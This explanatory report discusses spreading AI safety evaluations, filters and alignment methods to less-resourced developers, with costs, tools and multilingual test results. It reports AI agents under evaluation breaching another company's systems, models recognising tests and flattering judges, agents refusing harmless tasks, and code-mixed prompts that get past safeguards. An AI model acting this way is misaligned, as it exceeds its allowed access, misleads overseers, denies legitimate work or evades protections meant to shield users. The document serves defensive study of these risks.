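# Spreading AI Safety Techniques to Less-Resourced Developers: What International Technology Transfer Can Teach

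## What would be spread, to whom, and why?

AI safety techniques are the tests, protective measures and training methods that developers use to learn what an AI model can do, limit its misuse and make it behave as intended. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development agency, observed that a handful of large companies lead the development of AI. Most of the techniques come from those companies, from universities and from AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods. Many other organisations train, adapt or build on AI models with little money, computing power or specialist staff.

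Diplomats have recently taken up the question of whether the techniques can reach these less-resourced developers. In November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, where Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The summit also called for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

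Climate policy offers one precedent. Governments set up a Technology Mechanism under the UN climate convention, with a policy committee (the TEC) and a delivery body, the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN). The CTCN gives developing countries technical assistance on request, meaning expert help with a defined task rather than money or equipment. A similar body for AI safety would have to transfer something less tangible than a solar pump, and what it transferred would depend on the technique.

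### Three kinds of technique and their layers

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, a tester might ask a model several hundred questions about handling pathogens and count how many it answers as well as a specialist would. A safeguard prevents or limits harmful use. One example is a filter that checks every request and blocks those asking for help with a bomb. An alignment method trains a model to behave as its developers or users intend. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the training program adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that "alignment" can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).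 An alignment method that works well may therefore train models to follow the preferences of people outside the country that receives it.

Each technique has several layers, from code to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and never write down.

| Layer | Evaluation (questions on pathogens) | Safeguard (a request filter) | Alignment method (training on human preferences) |
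|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A program that puts the questions and scores the answers | The filter, and the program that places it between user and model | The training program |
| Data | The questions and the marking key | Labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests | Thousands of human judgements on pairs of answers |
| Computing power | Enough to run the model through the test | A little extra for every message, for as long as the service runs | Enough to retrain the model |
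| Written know-how | A paper on what the test measures and how to read the score | A policy on which requests to block | Published recipes and settings |
| Tacit knowledge | Telling real ignorance from a badly put question, or from a model that has recognised the test | Setting the threshold so that the filter stops abuse without turning away honest users | Noticing early that the model is learning to flatter its judges |

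Code, papers and data cost almost nothing to copy, but data goes stale. Once test questions turn up in a model's training data, its scores rise because it has already seen them. Some data is also dual-use, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm. For example, a good list of questions about pathogens also shows someone planning an attack what to study. Holders of such material can use tiered access, giving wider or narrower access depending on the risk and who is asking.

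Computing power cannot be copied, so someone has to buy, rent or lend it. Xinhua reported that the Bridgetown participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models.

Much of the knowledge in AI safety is probably tacit, because so little of the practice has settled. Bengio and colleagues report that scientists are still working out how best to safeguard models and that developers' approaches vary widely. Testing has also become harder to do well, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A tester who works only from the manual could miss this and record a reassuring score.

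### Three routes to AI capacity

Recipients can usefully be sorted by their route to AI capacity. In a November 2026 brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, named three routes for countries, which Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises: using existing AI systems, running or adapting openly available models, or building their own. The division also fits single organisations, and the route largely determines which techniques an organisation can apply.

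A chain of clinics might build an appointment assistant on a commercial model that it can reach only through the provider's interface. It can still evaluate the model from outside by sending questions and reading the answers. It can also put its own filter in front of the model and, if the assistant takes actions by itself, restrict which files and systems it can access. Training is mostly out of reach, although some providers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through the interface. In return, the provider does much of the work and can roll out a fix to every customer at once. Evaluation may be the most important technique for the clinics, since without it they have to rely on what the provider tells them. The Next Web (2026) reported a warning from the UN panel that poorer nations could become unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend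 on, and that the companies building the technology still run many of the safety assessments.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. A developer that starts from such a model can do everything the clinics can, and can also apply an alignment method, examine the model's internal computations or try to make it unlearn a dangerous subject. The developer also takes on the provider's duties. Bengio and colleagues warn that it inherits any flaws in the original model, and that the original developer cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt later fixes. The UN panel thought this route affordable because developers can adapt modest-cost language models using open models, rented computing power and curated local data.

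Resources can be scarce on both of these routes. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes researchers and practitioners in the Global South who often use off-the-shelf models with safety filters that somebody else designed in English, and who have little computing power or labelled data to correct those filters. The paper treats this as a matter of fairness as well as engineering.

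Developers who build a model from scratch can use the whole range of techniques. Only they can filter dangerous material out of the original training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken some useful abilities. But a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which is why the UN panel pointed to narrower systems for single tasks. Developers who build from scratch also have no upstream provider to catch their mistakes.

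Less-resourced developers exist in rich countries too. A four-person company in Lyon can lack computing power and safety specialists, just as a ministry in Lilongwe can. But there are still real gaps between regions. In *A new writing series*, written for the Brookings Institution, Okolo (2025) reported that African researchers' share of publications at AI conferences was below 0.05%, while developers in Southeast Asia had already produced many local multilingual models and benchmarks to test them.

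Some developers that release open-weight models are well funded, including Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI. The United Arab Emirates, which sponsors the Falcon series of models, has invested $500 million in AI research, infrastructure and development, according to Okolo, and the Emirati company G42 had published its own frontier AI safety framework by February 2025. Whether or not such laboratories want to apply safety techniques, they can pay for them, so technical assistance would mostly be wasted on them.

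### Diffusion and technology transfer

Diffusion is the spread of a technique among users by any route, including markets, free publication and imitation. Technology transfer is a narrower term for the deliberate passing of equipment, know-how and skills from those who have them to those who do not. If a student in Nairobi downloads and installs a free filter, the filter has diffused without any technology transfer. Transfer would occur if engineers from the laboratory that wrote the filter spent three months in Nairobi adjusting its thresholds with a local team, using local messages.

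The difference affects whether a new institution is needed, because an institution would have nothing to do where diffusion is enough. Code and papers spread by themselves, tacit knowledge mostly needs people to work side by side, and data falls somewhere between. According to Xinhua, the UN panel judged data to be the layer with the highest reuse value and the scarcest investment. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary on the network's website, adds that counts of chips, models and training courses are an incomplete measure, since a country also needs expertise, relevant data, working institutions and the capacity to evaluate AI systems.

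Existing aid may be weakest where transfer is most needed. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that most current projects provide assistance in phases, without continuous institutional support or ways to pass on knowledge, and calls for a multilateral mechanism to share and transfer technology. A project that ends after one phase may well end just as recipients would have begun to learn by doing. UNCTAD lists rapid diffusion among the features of AI, but nothing guarantees that safety techniques will spread as fast as the models.

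### Why careless developers elsewhere matter

Fairness is one reason to pay for all this, but self-interest probably counts for more with the governments that would have to pay, because failures of AI systems can cross borders. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The UN panel concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries. Risks from open-weight models cross borders more directly. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that once a developer has released the weights, the risks spread internationally and irreversibly, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

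Developers left to themselves will tend to invest too little in safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, explains that a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless company could devastate the whole industry, and that more such companies make it more likely that one will make a catastrophic error. That paper is about frontier companies, so applying its argument to small developers is an extrapolation.

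An invented example shows how much spreading safety techniques could matter. Suppose 3 leading developers each run a 1% risk of a serious failure in a given year, and 30 others each run a 5% risk. The chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.99³ × 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If safety techniques cut the risk for each of the 30 to 1%, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99³³, or about 28%. Eliminating the risk at the 3 leaders and leaving the other 30 unchanged would barely help, since 1 − 0.95³⁰ is still about 79%.

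The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the failures are independent. In practice, developers share components, and if all 30 adapt the same open-weight model, they inherit the same flaws and may fail together or not at all. In the extreme case, they are equivalent to a single developer with a 5% risk, and the starting figure drops from 79% to about 8%. Reducing the shared risk to 1% then gives about 4%, compared with 5% from perfecting the leaders, so spreading loses most of its advantage. The percentages also don't reflect that a shared failure would happen in 30 places at once. If developers did share a model in this way, it would make more sense to fix it before its release than to help 30 developers separately afterwards.

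The other assumption is that all failures are equally bad, but failures of weaker models may do less harm. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) takes as a premise that the more powerful a system is when it fails, the worse the outcome. In the example, spreading the techniques prevents 1.2 failures a year on average (30 developers times four percentage points), and perfecting the leaders prevents 0.03. Spreading therefore prevents more harm unless a failure at a leading developer does more than about 40 times as much harm as a failure elsewhere. A factor of 40 does not seem outlandish if the comparison is between losing control of a frontier system and a small chatbot giving bad medical advice.

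Deliberate misuse differs from accidents because an attacker can choose a model without safeguards, so protecting 29 out of 30 equally capable open-weight models does very little to prevent it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues discuss this as marginal risk, the risk that a new release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The danger of misuse therefore depends on the least careful developer of a capable open-weight model, and a programme to spread safeguards has to reach nearly all such developers before it does much to reduce misuse.

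### The case for working at the frontier

Those who would concentrate on the leading laboratories begin with how severe the harm could be. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) names dangers such as autonomous self-replication and frontier models that help to develop still more dangerous systems, and concludes that safety measures need coordination at the frontier of capability. The breach of Hugging Face also supports this focus, because it began in one of the best-resourced laboratories in the world. The immediate lesson that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. That is also a reason to be less confident in the invented example's assumption that leaders are five times as careful as the rest.

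Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, formalize the frontier view. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, and it rises at a constant speed. The risk is zero while the leader is at or below the threshold. Above it, the risk is positive and never falls as the gap grows. The trailing firm, however careless, adds nothing directly to the risk unless it takes the lead, because only the leader's capability enters the formula. Until then, it can affect the risk only by influencing the leader's decision to race or pause.

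Fudenberg and Koh adopt this structure to study racing between rivals and do not present it as a finding about small developers. The model also assumes that both firms share one safety threshold, so an advance in safety protects both as soon as it occurs. Advocates of spreading safety techniques would dispute this assumption, because outside the model a method can exist for years without reaching the developer that needs it. The Singapore Consensus of Bengio and colleagues describes a gap between the state of the art and the state of practice, and argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

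Much of the disagreement is about what happens as weaker models catch up. The same document puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so an ability that worries a leading laboratory this year may well be available for download next year. Someone who favours prioritising the frontier can reply that this delay gives people time to prepare: companies patch their software, laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA, and researchers finish the methods that everyone else will later use. This argument holds only if the preparations are finished in time and later developers adopt the methods. Bengio and colleagues report that models already surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that developers distribute these models with safeguards users can consistently get round.

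## Which safety techniques can a small developer already get, and at what cost?

Small developers can already get most of the code for safety techniques, and several good filters, for free. People's time, test material in the developer's own languages, and computing power for training are expensive.

### Running a test

A test harness is a program that puts questions to a model, collects the answers and marks them. The UK AI Security Institute builds a free one, *Inspect*, with Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. A tester installs it with one command, then defines a task with three parts. The dataset is a table with questions in one column and ideal answers, or guidance for marking, in another. The solver gets an answer from the model, either by sending the question once or by running an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer compares the answer with the ideal one. After the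 run, Inspect saves a log of the questions, answers and marks, which the tester can read in a browser.

One worked example in the documentation tests a model's computer security advice by asking how to store passwords for a login system. The ideal answer is strong salted hashing with an algorithm such as Argon2 or bcrypt. A good answer might be worded quite differently, so the scorer uses a language model to mark it. Beginners may not realise that the model under test marks its own work unless the tester names another grader. Mala Kumar of Humane Intelligence, an organisation that runs AI testing exercises, warned on a February 2026 panel that using similar models to judge themselves can amplify bias. Another panellist stressed the need for human spot checks, according to Digital Watch's *Driving Social Good with AI* (2026).

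Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made tests. It connects to over 20 commercial providers and can run models on the tester's own machine, so it suits both a clinic that rents a chatbot and a developer that has its own model weights. The tester pays only for the computing needed to run the model, and can limit each run's tokens (the word fragments that models process), time or cost.

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to test for tendencies that a fixed list of questions can easily miss, such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. An auditor model simulates a situation for the target model, the target responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. Small developers can use the same tool that Anthropic has used on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK institute made a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research.

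Later versions of Petri are meant to keep models from detecting that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced countermeasures along with 70 new scenarios. Version 3.0 has an add-on, Dish, that runs the test with the real product's standing instructions and surrounding software. That should suit small developers, who mostly need to know how their own application behaves. Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

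Project Moonshot is a free toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation for testing applications built on language models. Its basic unit is a recipe, which combines questions and expected answers, an optional template for phrasing the questions, a metric and a grading scale, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an open-source software directory. Ready-made "cookbooks" run tests recommended by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) covers five risks: invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to override an application's protections.

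The testing software is available, but many of the test questions it needs are not. In January 2026, IMDA listed a set on content that is harmful or illegal in a Western context as ready to use in Moonshot. The equivalent sets for Singapore and Southeast Asia were still in development, as were the sets on Singaporean and regional facts. A company offered one set of prompt attacks only on request, and the makers of another had published results but not the questions. IMDA recommended no public set for bias or data leaks, because the right questions depend on what the application is used to decide and which records it can access, so a clinic would have to write its own.

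### Filters on requests and answers

An input classifier estimates the probability that a user's request is harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the application refuses. An output classifier does the same for the model's answer. Developers use both because a harmless request can lead to a harmful answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts towards synthesis instructions after several paragraphs.

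After every token, an output filter from the small firm Astroware AI estimates the probability that the answer is harmful, so the application can cut the answer off midway. It does so if one token scores at least 0.975, which catches short harmful answers, or if two in a row score at least 0.70, which catches answers that gradually become harmful. A separate input filter, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), checks users' requests. An operator can update either filter without changing the main model.

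Several larger companies also give away filters. The table uses figures that Lenin and colleagues compiled for filters that check a model's answers. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a filter misses harmful answers or raises false alarms.

| Filter | Developer | Parameters | F1, English | F1, 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 8 billion | 70.5 | 65.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | 68.9 | 53.4 |
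| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Alibaba | 4 billion | 83.6 | 78.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 billion | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (two versions) | Astroware AI | 0.8 billion | 83.6 | 83.1 |

The comparison comes from the makers of the filter in the bottom row, who chose its English thresholds on the same tests used to score it. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each test and scored the other half, the English figure changed only slightly, to 83.3. The gpt-oss-safeguard result for 17 languages comes from a slightly different version of the test. Despite its good average, HaloGuard 2.0 missed about 30% of the harmful answers on one of the six English tests. Still, the table suggests that a small developer doesn't need a big filter, and a model with 0.8 billion parameters can run on fairly modest hardware.

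Developers don't necessarily pick the filter that scores best. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) lists 5.31 million downloads for Llama Guard 3 as of July 2026, against 446,000 for the largest Qwen3Guard-Gen. Llama Guard 3 had been out a year longer, which probably explains part of the gap.

Alibaba's Qwen Team released its filter under a licence that allows free use and modification. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the filter sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the operator decides whether to block the middle category. A children's helpline and a crime-fiction site could therefore use the same filter with different settings. The team advertises support for 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up nearly half of the training data and 11 other languages make up most of the rest. The remaining languages share 5.6%, so for most of the 119 the filter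 must rely largely on the underlying model's earlier training.

The developer gives OpenAI's filter a written policy and the text to check, and the filter returns a verdict with its reasoning (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. This could matter a good deal to groups whose needs differ from the default. One panellist in the Digital Watch report described an organisation supporting HIV patients that wanted adolescents to be able to discuss sexual health, a subject that most models avoid. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

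The smaller version fits on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, TechInformed reported from its model card, so it can run on a good desktop computer. But OpenAI acknowledges that running the model on all content can be slow and expensive, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. OpenAI screens text with small, fast classifiers and sends only the relevant part to its internal reasoning filter.

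A developer who wants to train such a classifier usually lacks the examples to train it on. *TRACE* (2026) lists the data behind filters that anyone can download, and for Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard that data is in-house. But one Nvidia filter has a named dataset of about 515,000 examples, and HaloGuard's multilingual version started from PolyGuardMix, a collection covering 17 languages.

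### What a laboratory's best filter costs to run

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are among the most heavily tested filters, but Anthropic does not share them. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the first version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

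The successor needs far less computation because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. A probe, which is a very simple classifier, reads the model's internal activity while the model writes. A larger classifier runs only when the probe's score is high, which happens in about 5.5% of traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

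The new system uses 3.5% of the computing that the previous generation of filters used, and it refuses 0.05% of real queries. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, which is consistent with 3.5% of the previous filters' 23.7% overhead, or about 0.8%. Other laboratories may use much more computing for different kinds of safeguards. OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing in some launches.

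A developer running an open-weight model could build a similar probe, but a company that rents a model through an interface has to rely on the provider to build one. Even a developer with the model's weights would need more than the published papers to build a working product. Sharma and colleagues left out certain details for security reasons, and Anthropic has not released the classifiers' weights. The team also produced harmful training examples using a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to be harmless.

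The cost of running a filter rises and falls with traffic, so it is small for a service with few users. The cost of building and testing one is almost the same however many users there are. This fixed cost is the harder one for a small developer to afford, and free filters are valuable mainly because someone else has already paid it.

### Alignment recipes and filtered training data

Researchers have published the main alignment methods in outline, and some have released accompanying data. Public collections such as BeaverTails and SafeRLHF pair questions and answers with human safety labels. A team that can't afford human judges can use a safety filter instead. The Qwen Team used its filter, Qwen3Guard, to provide part of the feedback for training a model and reported a large gain in safety without a loss of overall helpfulness.

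Published recipes tend to leave out the small decisions and the failures. When the Qwen Team doubled the proportion of safe examples in its training data, its filter became more permissive about borderline cases, so a developer who wasn't told the proportion could end up with a different filter. Lenin and colleagues, who are unusually open about their failures, report that they once relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. False alarms halved, but the share of harmful answers that the filter caught fell by 17 percentage points. In other runs, a standard choice of starting values made the training collapse. Both teams were building filters, but alignment training involves the same kinds of choice, and a team working from a paper would probably have to rediscover many of them.

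Open datasets also leave out the labellers' reasons, and a team in Dakar that downloads thousands of preferences can't ask the labellers why they preferred one answer to another.

Researchers have also published work on filtering dangerous material out of training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, compares 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens with and without such filtering. The strong filter used a list of terms and removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. Other versions filtered in several stages, one of which used ModernBERT, a small language model, to classify the text.

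Filtering takes little computing compared with training. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running a model over text takes about two. If a classifier with 0.4 billion parameters processed all 550 billion tokens used to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters, it would use (2 × 0.4) / (6 × 6.9), or about 2%, of the computing that training takes. If a list of terms first narrowed the text to a tenth, the share would fall to about 0.2%. These estimates are based on model sizes, and real pipelines have other overheads.

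The saving is of little use to developers who can't afford the training. An early-2025 Brookings essay on open-access AI in Africa cites a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African data-science platform, which found that only 1% had graphics processors on site. Another 4% paid for cloud access, but most of them could afford only about $1,000 a month, enough for roughly two hours a day on an old Nvidia A100 chip. The others worked on standard laptops or used free online tools with awkward limits. At two hours a day, and assuming the chip reaches 40% of its peak speed, training one model of the size in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 70 years. A developer with so little computing power would do better to download a model that someone else has already trained on filtered data.

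### A costed evaluation

Testing is much more affordable. Suppose a four-person team in Nairobi has adapted an open-weight model for a health information service in six languages. The team takes 500 free English prompts and pays native speakers to adapt them into the other five languages, at five minutes a prompt. It then runs all 3,000 prompts through the model. Each exchange uses 800 tokens, and an automatic grader needs 1,500 tokens for each answer because it also reads the marking guide. Two native speakers separately check a fifth of the answers, each spending three minutes on each answer.

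The Brookings figures imply that about 60 hours on an A100 cost $1,000, or $16.67 an hour. That is high for an old chip, so the example is more likely to overstate computing costs than understate them. It also assumes a speed of 500 tokens a second for both the model and the grader, and pay of $10 an hour.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the prompts | 2,500 prompts, 208 hours | $2,083 |
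| Running the model | 2.4 million tokens, 1.3 chip-hours | $22 |
| Automatic grading | 4.5 million tokens, 2.5 chip-hours | $42 |
| Human review | 600 answers, two reviewers, 60 hours | $600 |
| Total | | $2,747 |

Labor makes up nearly 98% of the cost, and it would cost more than computing at any wage above about 24 cents an hour. Even if computing cost ten times as much, it would be only about a fifth of the total. Having reviewers check every answer would raise their cost from $600 to $3,000, which is why teams use automatic graders and spot-check them.

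Adapting the prompts is the largest expense, and the one whose results others can reuse. A second team working in the same six languages could take the finished prompts and pay about $660 instead of $2,747. Tarunima Prabhakar, who builds open tools against online harms in India, made a similar point on the February 2026 panel. Prabhakar argued that building an evaluation system once is hard enough, and that organisations shouldn't split their limited resources across six attempts to build the same thing.

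For agents, computing would become the largest cost. If each test were a long task using 200,000 tokens, and the grader read the whole record, the team would process about 1.2 billion tokens. At the same speed and price, that would cost about $11,000. Reviewers would also need longer, and at half an hour per record, the review would cost $6,000. A small team would have to choose a few dozen agent tests carefully and accept a less certain result.

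### What a small team cannot easily buy

None of this covers tests for the most dangerous abilities. People who hold detailed question sets on weapons tend to restrict them, so a small developer may have to persuade someone with access to run the test, which can be difficult. Sienka Dounia, an African alignment researcher quoted in the Brookings essay, described meeting scepticism when asking for access to models. The essay argues that open access leaves African researchers dependent on companies that decide alone what to share and with whom.

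Expert testers are expensive too. For the first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked in every case. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it. At the $10 an hour in the Nairobi example, that time would cost more than $30,000, and people who know enough chemistry or biology to judge the answers charge a lot more. Testing the successor took about 1,700 more hours. Anthropic also had help from the British and American government institutes, which may well have less time to help with a health chatbot in Nairobi.

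Secure computing is harder for a small developer to get. Inspect can run an agent inside a sandbox, which keeps untrusted code away from the rest of the machine, and the software is free. This is probably enough for ordinary tests, but given the breach of Hugging Face, it may not be enough for a capable agent with hacking skills. A small team also has fewer people to set up the barriers and watch for a breach.

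Finally, small developers lack people who know what to test. Kumar recalled a primary healthcare organisation in Nigeria that wanted to build a benchmark but couldn't say whether it was worried about invented answers in Yoruba, bias in Hausa or something else. Kumar advised having subject experts probe the model to find where it failed before writing the benchmark. Humane Intelligence planned to release its software for such sessions as open source during 2026. The software can help organise a session, but developers still need experts, such as nurses who speak Yoruba, to recognise bad answers.

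Interpreting the results also takes skill. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their filter and found that the test's label was wrong in 19.4% of them. Another team might have taught its filter about 600 wrong answers by training it to match the test in every case.

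## Do safety techniques keep working in other models, languages and hands?

Developers have built and checked most of these techniques in English, on models they chose themselves. Software for testing models works almost anywhere, but safety training can weaken when users write in another language or when a developer retrains the model for a new task.

### The same safeguards in ten languages

The best evidence on languages comes from an international network of government AI safety institutes, which has run three joint tests. In the first, in late 2024, three institutes ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. NIST, the US standards agency, said the aim was to learn about joint testing rather than to produce new results.

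*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, which looked at safeguards. The institutes gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to break its rules. An AI judge marked the answers, then people who knew the language marked them, and the human verdict took precedence.

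One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Most languages were slightly behind English, and none trailed it by more than about 10–15%, a smaller gap than the research papers below suggest. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Models have plenty of Japanese text to learn from, so a shortage of data can't fully explain this. On privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages.

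The choice of model also mattered. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. A developer in Mombasa might therefore gain more by comparing a few models in Swahili before picking one than by trying to fix a poorly chosen one later.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test, in which two AI agents with simulated tools attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks gave the agents chances to commit fraud or leak sensitive information. On average, one agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%.

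These rates are less alarming than they look, because an agent needed competence as well as restraint to pass. Agents failed if they refused a harmless task or, for some kinds of harmless task, bungled it. In English, they failed to carry out roughly 30% of the harmless tasks. Some agents also noticed that their surroundings were simulated, which makes their behaviour a poorer guide to real use.

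English was slightly ahead overall, but only because of one of the two agents. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 40%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference. South Korea's institute also compared larger and smaller versions of the same models, with five runs of each. The larger versions were generally safer, with one exception, which puts small developers at a disadvantage because they can often afford to run only small models.

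### Who marks the answers?

The joint tests suggest that a small team testing in several languages shouldn't rely on an AI judge, even though human reviewers are the main expense. In the second test, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model being tested gave a warning followed by harmful content, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

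Judging agents was harder still. One judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges treated the request as harmless. Judges were usually more lenient than people, so a team that relies on them will probably overestimate how safe its product is.

The Nairobi team in the costed example had 3,000 answers in six languages and paid people to check a fifth of them. If its judge were wrong 15% of the time, about 450 verdicts would be wrong, and the checks would catch only about 90. The team would do better to estimate its failure rate from the human-checked answers alone. With 100 of those per language and a true pass rate of 85%, each language's estimate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That is enough to detect a collapse in the safeguards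 in one language, but not a modest weakness. The judge can still help by picking out other answers for people to read.

The questions need as much care as the marking. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that machine translation kept slipping into Mandarin. It also judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts made no sense in that setting. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but its Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so helping someone copy the poem would not have been infringement. Models answering in French, Korean, Japanese or Farsi tended to avoid blunt refusals, which speakers would find rude, and a marker looking for "I can't help with that" could miss a polite refusal.

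Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is not enough and that testers should also adapt names, places and references. The UN's scientific panel reached a similar view in its November 2026 brief. According to UNIN, the panel found that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages and that users can bypass protections more easily in some of them. It pointed to test sets that countries develop with native speakers. Secretary-General António Guterres said the problem extends from African languages to Caribbean creoles (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

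### Why protection learned in English weakens

Developers do most of their safety training and attack testing in English. A model trained on thousands of refusals of harmful English requests may learn to respond to the wording as much as the intention, so it may not refuse the same requests in another language. Tokenizers, which split text into the units a model processes, can add to the problem because early ones suited English far better than languages with other scripts or complex word forms.

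*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) tried to observe this inside the model. It tested three small models on prompts that mixed English with one of ten other languages, as many bilingual people do every day. In one model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 9% in English to about 69% in mixed text. The rate exceeded 90% in some Arabic and Hindi settings.

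The researchers then estimated how much each word influenced the answer. In mixed sentences, words such as "violence" had less influence than in the English versions. The surrounding words seemed to matter more than the offensive ones, which fits the idea that the models relied on familiar English sentences. This shift accompanied the failure, but the estimates don't prove that it caused the failure.

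Translating the input recovered roughly 80% of the lost safety. If that held for the model whose failure rate rose from 9% to 69%, the model would still fail on about 21% of harmful requests, more than twice the English rate. The method also depends on a good translator, and the experience with Cantonese suggests that it may work worst in the languages that most need it.

### What small-scale retraining recovers

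*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* concludes optimistically from this research that developers can repair much of the damage without retraining a whole model. Its main example, the method in *Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025), changes only about 3% of a model's parameters.

The method first looks for the attention heads, components that carry information between words, that matter most when the model does simple tasks in a given language, such as naming a country's capital. The researchers then train a second copy of the model on harmful answers and record how its parameters differ from the original's. Finally, they subtract part of that difference from the original, but only in the chosen heads:

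new parameters = original − λ × (harmful copy − original)

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. The team tested the correction on four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, in 12 languages. The models' general ability hardly changed. Llama 3.1, for example, scored 72.9 instead of 73 on a broad knowledge test.

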